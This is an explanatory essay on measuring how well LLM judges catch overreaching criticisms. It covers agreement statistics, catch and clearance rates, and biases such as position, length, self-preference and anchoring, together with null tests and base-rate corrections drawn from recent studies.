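| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.6% | about 722 (93%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.2% | about 682 (88%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.2% | about 682 (88%) |

The model figures in the last column are calculated from the published percentages. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first expert about 798 times and with the second about 775 times, for a total of about 1,573 agreements. On the 129 items where the experts split, any verdict agrees with exactly one of them, so these items account for 129 of the agreements. The rest come from items where the model agreed with both experts, each counted twice, so halving the remainder gives about 722 such items.

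A judge that always answers "correct" would therefore beat all three models on raw agreement. It would also have a higher AC1, about 0.88 compared with an average of 0.84 for Claude Opus 4.7. But it would be useless, because it would pass all 36 criticisms that both experts rejected.

The result does support the narrower claim that an author who used Claude Opus 4.7 as a filter would lose few of the criticisms that two experts would both accept. The model made about 57 errors on the items where the experts agreed. Even if every error was a rejection of a criticism that both experts accepted, it still accepted at least 92% of those criticisms.

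We don't know how many bad criticisms the judge would catch, because the published agreement rates don't separate the two kinds of error. For GPT-5.4, the researchers' review of its mistakes lists 13 of the 36 bad criticisms as accepted, which would mean a catch rate of 64%. With so few items, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 48% to 78%. Even the 64% is doubtful, because the review counts only 54 errors in total, while the agreement rates imply about 97.

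The results are slightly better on machine-written criticisms, where the experts' kappa was 0.47, compared with 0.12 on criticisms by human reviewers. If both experts accepted the same share of the machine-written criticisms, the same calculation puts that share at about 86.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first expert on 88.2%, about six more items out of 340 than a judge that always answers "correct", which is too few to show much skill.

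The same problem is more extreme for the question about evidence. When both experts gave the same verdict, they called the evidence sufficient 351 times and insufficient six times. A judge's 85% or 87% agreement on this question is therefore almost no evidence of whether it can recognise an unsupported criticism.

The models showed some skill on a harder task, which was to predict how the two experts would jointly rate each item, choosing from ten outcomes that included disagreement. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 44.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 30.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.0%. Kim and colleagues compare these figures with the 10% expected from random choice. But a judge that always predicted the most common outcome, in which the experts accept the criticism and disagree about its significance, would be right 32.8% of the time, and only Claude Opus 4.7 did better than that.

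### Correlation and ranking error

When raters give scores instead of verdicts, researchers often use Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Suppose an expert gives three critiques of a text overall scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.9, and a judge gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95. The correlation is a perfect 1 because the judge's score is always 0.5 plus half of the expert's. Yet a filter that passed everything the judge scored 0.5 or more would let all three through, including the one the expert considered worthless. Even when a judge's correlation is high, someone still has to set a cutoff using human ratings.

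Cooper and colleagues use the weighted pairwise ranking error, which measures only how well the judge orders critiques of the same text. For each pair, the error is 0 if the judge prefers the same critique as the expert. If the judge prefers the other one, the error is the difference between the expert's two scores, and if the judge rates them equally, it is half that difference. They average the errors over all pairs for a text, and then over all texts.

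Suppose a judge scores the same three critiques 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. It puts only the two weak critiques in the wrong order, so its error is 0.2 / 3, or about 0.07. A judge that scored them 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 would put the worthless critique above both others, and its error would be (0.2 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.37. The weighting makes sense because an expert who scores two critiques at 0.43 and 0.45 might well reverse them on another day.

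Ranking error compares two critiques of the same text, so it doesn't show whether either one overreaches. It also leaves out texts with only one critique, and the 2025 dataset had many of those. Results from the remaining texts are noisy because few of them have both good and bad critiques.

Measures of absolute distance avoid these problems but favor judges that hedge. Suppose the expert's scores are all 0 or 1 and a judge identifies the right one 80% of the time. If it also answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.2 or 0.8 instead, the error falls to 0.16, although it is no better at telling the two scores apart. On the 2025 dataset, only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error on the overall score than a judge that gave every critique the average score, a little over 0.3. As with the Nature-family papers, comparing a judge with a constant answer is a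 quick way to check whether a good result reflects any ability to tell critiques apart.

### Model scores on conceptual critiques

These are some of the ranking errors that Cooper and colleagues published in September 2025. They used a simple prompt and measured the errors against Emery Cooper's ratings. Lower is better.

| Judge | Weighted pairwise ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
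| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

The margins of error are about 0.02 either way, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. Newer and larger models generally did better, although Cooper and colleagues had thought that training a model to please its users, or to avoid questioning accepted ideas, might make it a worse judge of philosophy. The table is now a historical record, and the lower errors in the August 2026 fine-tuning experiment can't simply be added to it because they were measured on different test critiques.

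By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 ratings, and the headline measure had changed to correlation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, explains that a model's score is the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

Based on how closely the experts agree, Cooper and colleagues expect that the best possible judge would score about 85 rather than 100, because the human ratings contain errors that no judge could predict. In a simple model where two experts' scores correlate at r and their errors are independent, a judge whose scores matched the true quality of every critique would correlate with each expert at the square root of r. A limit of 0.85 would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.72 between experts.

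A judge could still exceed 85 without being better than the experts. Emery Cooper has rated all but 16 of the critiques, so a judge trained on her ratings could learn her habits as well as her standards. Scores near the limit would be more convincing if the judge also scored that high against raters whose ratings were not used to train it.

The published headline figure, the Conceptual Reasoning Index, combines this test with two others. Judging critiques counts for 60% of the index, the consistency of a model's stated beliefs for 20%, and multiple-choice questions in decision theory for 20%. In August 2026 the top model, Claude Opus 5, had an overall score of 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 and an estimated ceiling of about 91. Its score for judging critiques must be at least 56, because perfect results on the other two parts would contribute 40 points, and (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56.

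Cooper and colleagues report that the best models were still well below the limit of 85 for critiques. Index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and they loosely estimated that the critique test would start to lose its ability to distinguish between models around August 2027. The index measures how well a model grades critiques in general, so a team that wants to filter overreach would still need to measure how often its judge catches overreach in its own critic's output.

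### Judges that agree with each other

In the experts' and models' ratings of significance, Kim and colleagues found a reason to be cautious about trusting a verdict just because several models agree on it.

| Who is compared | Same significance rating | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 59.9% | 0.44 |
| A model and an expert | 54.0% to 64.5% | 0.43 to 0.55 |
| Two models | 85.3% to 89.3% | 0.83 to 0.88 |

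The models agree with each other far more often than they agree with an expert or than two experts agree with each other. They seem to share a standard for what matters that differs somewhat from the experts' standard. Kim and colleagues say they can't tell which is closer to the truth, but a vote among the three models would mostly repeat the models' shared standard. This matters for overreach because many complaints about machine critics concern criticisms given the wrong weight. The human ratings are a shaky standard here too, since the two experts agreed less often on significance than on correctness (85.8%) or evidence (88.0%), though significance had three possible answers instead of two.

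*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in legal reasoning. GPT-5.4 analysed cases on freedom of expression from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three senior law students compared its analyses with the court's own reasoning in 22 cases. They rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly the model had carried out each of four legal steps, such as deciding whether a restriction was lawful. They also rated whether each analysis was concise. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 rated the analyses using the same instructions.

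The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works for more than two raters and for ordered scales. On thoroughness, alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. Each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average: 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent with each other but not a valid substitute for human raters.

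That conclusion is broader than the finding supports. On conciseness, the models agreed no more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.08 against 0.11. On thoroughness, the students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, despite their low alpha. Nearly all of those ratings were 4 or 5, so much of this closeness would be expected by chance, which alpha corrects for.

The low alpha also limits how well any judge could have matched the students' ratings. If alpha is a fair measure of one student's reliability, the average of three students has a reliability of about 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a judge that knew the true quality of each step could then expect a correlation of only about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23) with that average. Compared with that limit, 0.33 is respectable, but 0.16 is still poor. The study clearly shows that agreement among models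 does not prove they are accurate, but the students' ratings are too noisy to establish how inaccurate the models were.

The students and the models did agree on which prompt produced the best analyses overall and which produced the worst. A judge may therefore be good enough to compare two critics over many items but still be unreliable on a single item, and authors have to decide about single items.

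### Sound criticisms that nobody recorded

Comparing a critic's output with a list of faults people have already recorded is cheaper than rating every item by hand. Anything not on the list counts as a false alarm. Like a reward based on overlap with a human critique, this test penalises valid points that nobody had recorded.

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations that scientists have not admitted in their papers. Five critics each look for one kind of problem, such as weak methods or missing details, while another model defends the paper and makes them revise or withdraw their claims. A final review corrects the category and severity of the remaining claims. The researchers tested the system against 1,905 limitations in 414 papers. Models had extracted these limitations from conference reviews and from later papers that criticised the earlier work.

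On 100 of these papers, only 40.3% of the system's claims matched a limitation on the list, so about 60% looked like false alarms. But when two people and two models rated a sample of the claims for validity, the average was 4.3 out of 5. If the sample was typical, the unmatched claims averaged at least about 3.8, even if every matched claim received a 5. Many of them must have seemed at least plausible to the raters, though the models' ratings may have been too high. *Tree-of-Concerns* therefore describes its precision figures as lower bounds.

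The length of the list also caps the score. The list has an average of 4.6 limitations per paper, so a critic that raised ten separate concerns about a typical paper could match at most about 46% of them, even if all ten were right.

Lists of this kind can also be unfair in the other direction. Nearly half of this one comes from later papers, and 42% of the limitations that every tested system missed required knowledge of subsequent work. A critic that had only the paper could not have found these, and an author could reasonably object to some of them as hindsight.

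The entries themselves seem accurate. Two people checked 100 of them, and their kappa was 0.88 on whether an entry faithfully reported its source and 0.82 on whether the paper had left the limitation unstated. Kim and colleagues' scientists agreed much less, with kappas of 0.28 on correctness and 0.31 on significance. The two studies differ in many ways, but checking an entry against its source is probably easier than deciding whether a criticism is right or how much it matters. A team with little time for human rating could have one person answer simple factual questions and save the second rater for harder ones.

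When measuring a judge of overreach, it is safest to treat unmatched criticisms as unrated rather than wrong. Having raters grade a random sample of them is enough to estimate how many are sound and to test whether the judge can tell the sound ones from the unsound ones.

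## Testing the judge for known biases

Comparing a judge with human raters shows how often it is wrong, but not why. Sometimes the cause is bias, meaning that a feature irrelevant to whether a criticism is fair, such as its length or who wrote it, pushes the verdict in one direction. Most tests for bias change only that feature and check whether the verdict changes, so they need few human ratings. Agreeableness, the most damaging bias in a judge of critiques, is the main exception.

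### Agreeableness

An agreeable judge approves almost every criticism, including criticisms of invented faults, and the author model then changes work that was sound. Detecting this bias requires a set of bad criticisms, because an agreeable judge gets nearly all the fair ones right.

Jain and colleagues had such a set in the invalid comments that models wrote on 366 faulty student programs. Most of their 14 judges approved over 96% of the valid comments but caught under 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also approved the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. With only 7.5% of comments invalid, a judge with those rates would reject nearly four valid comments for every invalid one it caught.

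The study provides limited evidence about overreach because its catch rate covers only false comments, not inflated ones. Comments that were redundant or only suggested tidier code counted as valid. The prompt may also have encouraged the judge to agree with the comments, since it attributed them to a teaching assistant and its sample answer began with a comment graded valid.

Jain and colleagues tried three ways of combining the 14 judges. A majority vote did little, because more than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. A minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges reject it, did better. The third method, a regression, estimates what share of a critic's comments are valid instead of grading each comment.

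| Method | Catch rate | Clearance rate | Largest error in the estimated share of valid comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 19.2% | not given | 4.8 points |
| Minority veto, four votes | 30.9% | 95.5% | 2.8 points |
| Regression, five annotated sets | does not apply | does not apply | 1.2 points |

The small errors in the last column can mislead. Out of 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid, the veto would miss about 52 invalid ones and dismiss about 42 valid ones. These mistakes nearly cancel, so the estimated share of valid comments would be off by only one point, even though the veto would misjudge more than 90 comments.

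The regression starts from the share of comments, P, that a judge approves. If g is the true share of valid comments, then

P = g × clearance rate + (1 − g) × (1 − catch rate)

Human labels for a few critics determine the judge's two rates, and the equation then gives g for a new critic. Suppose a judge with a clearance rate of 96% and a catch rate of 25% approves 91% of a new critic's comments. Then g = (0.91 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or 76%. An approval rate of 92% would raise g to 81%. Because a one-point change in the approval rate changes g by almost five points, the method pools many judges and relies heavily on human labels. Without any labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. With one annotated critic it matched the veto, and with five its largest error fell to 1.2 points.

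The method also assumes that a judge's two rates stay the same from one critic to the next. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it would fail if a new critic's invented faults were more convincing. The regression can help a team choose a critic or estimate a base rate, but it can't identify which criticisms an author should ignore.

The 14 judges date from 2025 or earlier. More recent judges are still often lenient, at least in other work. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task, which made up two-thirds of all errors, though GPT-5.2 and a Claude Haiku model leaned towards strictness.

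Models that review code directly tend to err the other way. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which 12 current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct circuit designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. Both findings may occur because a model that too readily believes in faults will report false ones as a critic and accept false ones from other critics as a judge. Neither study tests this, but the possibility is a good reason not to infer a judge's strictness from the same model's behaviour as a critic.

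An easy way to test a judge for agreeableness is to take work that is certainly correct, write plausible but false criticisms of it, and mix them with fair ones. Whoever writes the false criticisms already knows they are false, so nobody has to rate them. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the critic's own, so the test should also include some errors the critic actually made.

### Lenient and strict prompts

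The obvious way to make a judge less agreeable is to ask it to be strict, and judges do respond to such requests. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts on whether an AI agent's behaviour was safe, depending on the judge. Over 99% of the changes went in the expected direction. The prompt's length and detail also matter. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 judge designs, all at least 92.7% accurate on a benchmark with clear answers. Their leniency rate was 81.3% with a basic prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one, so two judges with similar accuracy can treat doubtful cases very differently.

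A stricter judge is not necessarily more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton told a model to act as a "harsh, but fair evaluator" of short explanations written by four models. The scores fell and spread out, which Overton considers an improvement, but the study had no human ratings to show whether the lower scores were more accurate. The judge's coherence score for its own explanations fell from 4.86 to 3.63 out of 5, a much larger drop than for the other three models, and Overton could not explain why.

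*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in which a benchmark marks one as better. The judges could also declare a tie. With a strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B declared 67 ties out of 204 instead of one, which reduced its wrong choices from 35 to 16 but also its correct ones from 168 to 120. With Qwen3.6-35B, the strict prompt reduced the correct choices and slightly increased the wrong ones. Two other models hardly changed.

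Telling a judge of critiques to be "strict" is ambiguous, because it could be strict about the critique or about the work being critiqued. A judge that is strict about the work will accept more criticisms of it, which is the opposite of what the team wants. The prompt should specify that the critic has to show that the fault exists.

Small asymmetries in a prompt can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues told their judges to argue against their own first verdict on each criticism. The instructions let a judge change a verdict of "incorrect" if the defence was convincing, but did not offer the same option for a verdict of "correct", so reconsidering could only make the judge more lenient.

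A judge's verdicts can also shift when the prompt describes their consequences. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested this on three judges of harmful answers by telling them what their verdicts would lead to, such as retraining or deploying the model under test. For one type of answer, the share that DeepSeek-R1 flagged as unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the prompt mentioned deployment. A judge of critiques probably shouldn't be told that its approval will trigger another round of revision.

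To compare prompts, a team can run each one on the same labelled items and look at the catch rate and the clearance rate together. If one rate rises and the other falls, the prompt may only have moved the judge's threshold.

### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer whichever option comes first, or whichever comes last. It matters most when the judge compares two critiques. Swapping their order and asking again tests for it.

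Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges for position bias in *Reliability without Validity*, a study of about 541,000 judgments. They showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094.

Two widely used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) and Qwen 3 8B (0.192), scored above 0.10. Both were also extremely consistent, with test-retest reliabilities of 0.988 and 0.992, where 1 would mean the same verdicts on every run. Repeating a question is a poor test of whether a judge is right, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless.

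Earlier studies found that swapping the order of the answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. Norman and colleagues found that the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, a collection of human preferences between answers, and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Order bias is therefore less of a concern for the best recent models, but it remains a concern for cheap models and difficult comparisons.

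A judge can also have a low bias score and still reverse many of its verdicts, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 scored only 0.020, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that, on a different benchmark, it changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed. A team should report the share of reversed verdicts as well as the bias score.

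The usual remedy for position bias in pairwise comparisons is to ask in both orders and treat a reversed verdict as a tie. A judge that grades single items has no pair to swap, but position can still matter if it receives a list. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compares judges that checked an answer against several criteria in one batch with judges that took the criteria one at a time. Batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge more permissive, by an amount that varied with a criterion's place in the list. Batching may well affect verdicts on critique items in the same way, and a team can test for this by shuffling the items.

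### Length

Older studies warned that judges favour long answers. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They compare this with research from around 2023 that attributed much more of the variation in verdicts to length and style, and conclude that length bias no longer needs to come first when validating a judge.

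That conclusion holds only for the conditions they tested, which were one prompt for comparing two answers in English, with built-in reasoning switched off in the models that have it. A correlation also can't separate the effect of length from that of quality, since a longer answer may be better or worse for other reasons. A more direct test adds harmless filler to one answer and checks whether the verdict changes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, that test gave a bias of 0.547 for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, although MiniMax M2.7 had a correlation of 0.0004 in Norman and colleagues' study.

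Padding critiques is a better test for length bias than comparing verdicts on long and short ones. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT's longer critiques were more likely to contain nitpicks and invented bugs, so a judge that rejected long critiques more often might be right. But if the judge changes its verdict on the same criticism after someone adds two empty sentences, it is biased by length. Splitting critiques into short items before judging them removes much of the opportunity for this bias.

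### A model's own critiques

A judge may also be too lenient toward criticisms that it or a related model wrote. This is a risk whenever one model is both critic and judge, or when an author model judges its own revisions. The bias is hard to measure because a model's own work may actually be better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures self-preference by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge in this study of medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding the authors' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

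*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference using work that carried no trace of any model's writing style. Ten models chose sets of requirements for a story from a shared pool, then judged one another's choices. Self-preference disappeared when the choices were unlabeled. When labels were added, judges raised the scores of choices marked as their own and lowered those marked as another model's, even when the labels were false.

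Together, the two studies suggest that labels can bias a judge, and that something in the text can do so even without labels. A judge that reads a critic's prose may therefore favour its own writing even when the source is hidden.

Other studies find a smaller preference for a judge's own model family, or none. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracts the human ratings and the average opinion of unrelated judges, and finds no detectable preference. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had judges compare feedback, which is closer to critique. The Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 percentage points and the Llama judge by 2.6, while the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harder on its own. That study treats the other judges' average as neutral, so it would miss a bias that all the judges share, such as the overrating of weak model-written critiques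 in the fine-tuning experiment.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that judges show self-preference even when they check answers against set criteria. On a medical and a coding benchmark, the bias was greater for longer answers.

Kim and colleagues tested whether judges of scientific criticism favour their own model family by comparing how often each judge agreed with an expert about its own family's criticisms and about machine criticisms in general. On correctness, GPT-5.4 agreed more often about its own family's criticisms (90.0% against 85.3%), while Claude Opus 4.7 (85.7% against 88.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (82.9% against 84.7%) agreed less often about theirs. Kim and colleagues call this an uneven self-preference. But agreement rates can't show favouritism, since a judge that approved everything from its own family would also score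 well. It would be better to compare how many bad criticisms the judge approves from each family.

Using a judge from another company is a sensible but incomplete precaution. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like themselves, even when another company made those models.

### Earlier scores and verdicts

Anchoring occurs when an earlier judgment pulls a later one towards it. In a refinement loop, the judge may see that a criticism failed last time or that another reviewer approved it.

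*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests whether seeing an earlier score influences a judge. The judge grades the same work from 0 to 5 under three conditions: with no history, with a note that the work is a revision, and with that note plus an earlier score. The earlier score is random and always below the pass mark, so a judge that evaluates the work independently should give the same average in all three conditions. A similar test for judging critiques would attach a random earlier verdict to each critique.

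A false warning can mislead a judge even when the judge checks the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that had moved a database. Two copies of a judge inspected the result, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But one copy had also received a false warning from an earlier screening. It treated the warning as expert opinion and gave the agent a failing grade.

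Kim and colleagues found anchoring within single conversations, as with the reviews of the silicon light source. In another of their examples, several model critics raised the same concern about replication, and GPT-5.4 called it significant each time, in nearly identical words, while the experts considered it marginal. This is weaker evidence of anchoring, because a consistent judge should give similar criticisms the same grade, so GPT-5.4 may have repeated an ordinary error. A team can distinguish anchoring from a repeated error by having the judge grade each item alone and then again after a random selection of other items.

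### Errors in judging scientific criticism

Kim and colleagues also read GPT-5.4's disagreements with the experts and sorted them by cause. Most of its errors about correctness came from the partial-evidence trap described earlier, which works against agreeableness because it makes the judge reject fair criticisms.

In one case, a paper reported sampling a signal 800 times a second, but a critic found that the published code allowed only about two samples a second. GPT-5.4 rejected this criticism because the authors might have used different code. Both experts accepted the criticism because nobody could check the claim against unpublished code. In another case, a reviewer complained that a paper had no ablation study, an experiment that removes one component at a time to see what each contributes. GPT-5.4 pointed to a comparison between versions of the method, but the experts sided with the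 reviewer because that comparison did not isolate the component in question.

GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake with criticisms that sounded technical, accepting bad ones. Gemini 3.0 Pro claimed that a biology paper attempted something "mathematically impossible", citing a real problem with inferring absolute quantities from relative ones. GPT-5.4 agreed, but both experts rejected the criticism because the paper's method corrects for that problem. Models wrote 10 of the 13 bad criticisms that GPT-5.4 accepted in this analysis. One could test for this bias by restating each criticism in plain words and asking the judge again. The judge could guard against it by citing the step in the paper that fails.

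Kim and colleagues conclude that the judge holds human reviewers to a stricter standard than AI reviewers, and call the difference statistically meaningful. Humans wrote 29 of the 41 fair criticisms that GPT-5.4 dismissed, which seems to support this conclusion, but they also wrote most of the criticisms overall. If the two experts accepted about the same share of criticisms, we can use the published agreement rates to estimate how many fair and bad criticisms came from human and AI reviewers.

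| GPT-5.4's error | Human criticisms | Machine criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, though both experts accepted it | 29 of about 470 (6%) | 12 of about 273 (4%) |
| Accepted, though both experts rejected it | 3 of about 11 (27%) | 10 of about 25 (40%) |

Both differences are in the direction Kim and colleagues describe, but they are small enough to be due to chance. The individual cases are more suggestive. In one, a reviewer answered a question about reproducibility with "no really" and a vague remark about limited data. GPT-5.4 rejected this as aimed at the wrong target, while both experts accepted it. The judge's prompt also mentioned that some reviewers were human and some were AI, so if the differences are real, they could come from the wording or from the label. Giving the judge the same criticism in rough and in polished language, with and without a label, would separate the two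 effects.

### Null tests

In a null test, the judge compares two things that do not differ, so any preference is an error. Usami and colleagues call a preference between exact duplicates "dark current", after the faint signal that a light sensor gives in total darkness.

Most judges pass the simplest test, which asks them to compare two identical answers. In the main experiment, two Qwen models saw 102 such pairs under two prompts and called every pair a tie. This result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 2.9%, because a judge with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 102 tries. In a later run, gpt-oss-120b twice preferred one of two identical answers.

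Exact duplicates are easy to recognise. Llama-3.1-8B called all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts ties. When the texts were worded differently but met the same requirements, it picked a winner every time, and in 58 of 60 pairs it chose the text in the same position. It also picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank texts, which matters if a critic sometimes returns nothing.

A judge can also pass every null test by calling everything a tie, so Usami and colleagues pair each null test with a test in which one answer really is better. With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B had no false preferences between duplicates but chose the better answer only 59% of the time. Another Qwen model passed both tests overall on a larger set of 485 tasks, but under the strict prompt it chose correctly in only 58 of 154 comparisons about following precise instructions.

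The null test for a judge of single critiques is to submit the same criticism twice, changing only something irrelevant, such as the wording or the reviewer's name. The matching test is to make a small change that should alter the verdict. For example, one could add to the fair remark about "clearly" in the Aunt Dahlia argument a claim that the word ruins the argument.

Judges may be poor at noticing when a small edit changes a claim's meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with such edits. On scales from 0 to 1, they scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the meaning changed. They were better at noticing when an edit widened a claim's scope than when it made the claim stronger. A critic that exaggerates a real fault is making a stronger claim, so inflated criticisms may be especially hard for a judge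 to catch.

### A minimum set of tests

Norman and colleagues recommend five steps to take before relying on a judge. The steps are meant for judges that compare two answers, so the right-hand column adapts them to a judge that assesses one critique at a time.

| Recommended step | Equivalent for single critiques |
|---|---|
| Report Cohen's kappa alongside raw agreement | Add the catch rate and the clearance rate |
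| Present each pair in both orders | Shuffle the items in a batch, and swap the order in which the prompt lists the possible verdicts |
| Repeat the judgments at least three times, with randomness turned down and no stored answers | The same |
| Use at least two benchmarks, one about preference and one about correctness | Use at least two kinds of work, such as code with known faults and arguments that experts have graded |
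| If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 | If verdicts hardly ever vary, check that they change when a fair criticism becomes an exaggerated one |

The fourth step matters because a good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but close to last on JudgeBench.

The first step is sound, but Norman and colleagues overstate the evidence for it. They report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points, and attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third. At that rate, a raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Their raw figure excludes comparisons that the human raters called ties, while their kappa appears to include them. If it does, much of the gap arises because the two figures were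 calculated on different sets of comparisons.

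## Deciding whether the judge's errors are tolerable

Once a team knows its judge's catch rate and clearance rate, it has to decide whether the judge is good enough to use. That depends on how many of the critic's items overreach and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### A thousand criticisms

Suppose a critic produces 1,000 items, of which 150 overreach and 850 are fair. This 15% base rate is plausible because it is close to the share of machine criticisms that raters marked as incorrect in Kim and colleagues' study. The table compares two judges with one that approves everything. The lenient judge resembles most of the models Jain and colleagues tested on comments about student programs.

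| | Approves everything | Lenient judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Clearance rate | 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Overreaching items flagged | 0 | 37.5 | 120 |
| Fair items flagged | 0 | 34 | 85 |
| Agreement with human raters | 85% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | no flags | 52% | 59% |
| Overreach among items passed on | 15% | 12% | 4% |

The stronger judge catches three times as many overreaching items as the lenient one, but its agreement with human raters is only three points higher. If the team deletes everything the stronger judge flags, four in ten of the deleted criticisms will be fair.

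Deleting everything the stronger judge flags removes 120 overreaching criticisms and 85 fair ones, so it helps only if losing a fair criticism is less than about 1.4 times as harmful as letting an overreaching one through (120 / 85). If losing a fair one is more harmful than that, the team is better off without a judge. The lenient judge is never the best of the three options, however the team weighs the two errors.

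The team could also have a person check the 205 flagged items. At the pace of the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study, this would take about 32 hours, compared with 158 hours for all 1,000 items.

The stronger judge's flags become less reliable when overreach is rarer, even if its two rates stay the same.

| Overreaching items per 1,000 | Items flagged | Share of flags that are right | Agreement with raters | Agreement if it approved everything |
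|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 310 | 77% | 87.0% | 70% |
| 150 | 205 | 59% | 88.5% | 85% |
| 50 | 135 | 30% | 89.5% | 95% |
| 10 | 107 | 7% | 89.9% | 99% |

When fewer than about 11% of criticisms go too far, this judge agrees with human raters less often than one that approves everything. It may still be useful for finding criticisms that a person should check, but deleting everything it flags would mostly remove fair ones. A team that switches to a more careful critic should therefore recalculate these figures before keeping the old judge.

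### Correcting the share of flagged items

The stronger judge flags 20.5% of the items, although only 15% overreach. If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for this with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model judges. The formula rearranges the equation behind Jain and colleagues' regression, with flagged items in place of approved ones:

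base rate = (flagged share + clearance rate − 1) / (catch rate + clearance rate − 1)

For the stronger judge, this is (0.205 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.105 / 0.70, or 15%.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. When J is low, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the estimate. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by 1.4 points for the stronger judge and by almost five for the lenient one, whose J is 0.21.

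Kim and colleagues used this correction when they measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of items. On 164 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, it recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of 94 non-matching ones (a specificity of 96.8%).

| Pairs of criticisms from | Judged the same | After correction |
|---|---|---|
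| Two different models | 20.7% | 20.9% |
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% |

With the correction, two models make the same criticism about six times as often as two people do, up from about three and a half times without it. But the specificity estimate depends on only three errors by GPT-5.4 in 94 pairs. With one error, the corrected figure for human reviewers would be 5.7%, and with five it would be 0.8%. Kim and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0% to 7.7%.

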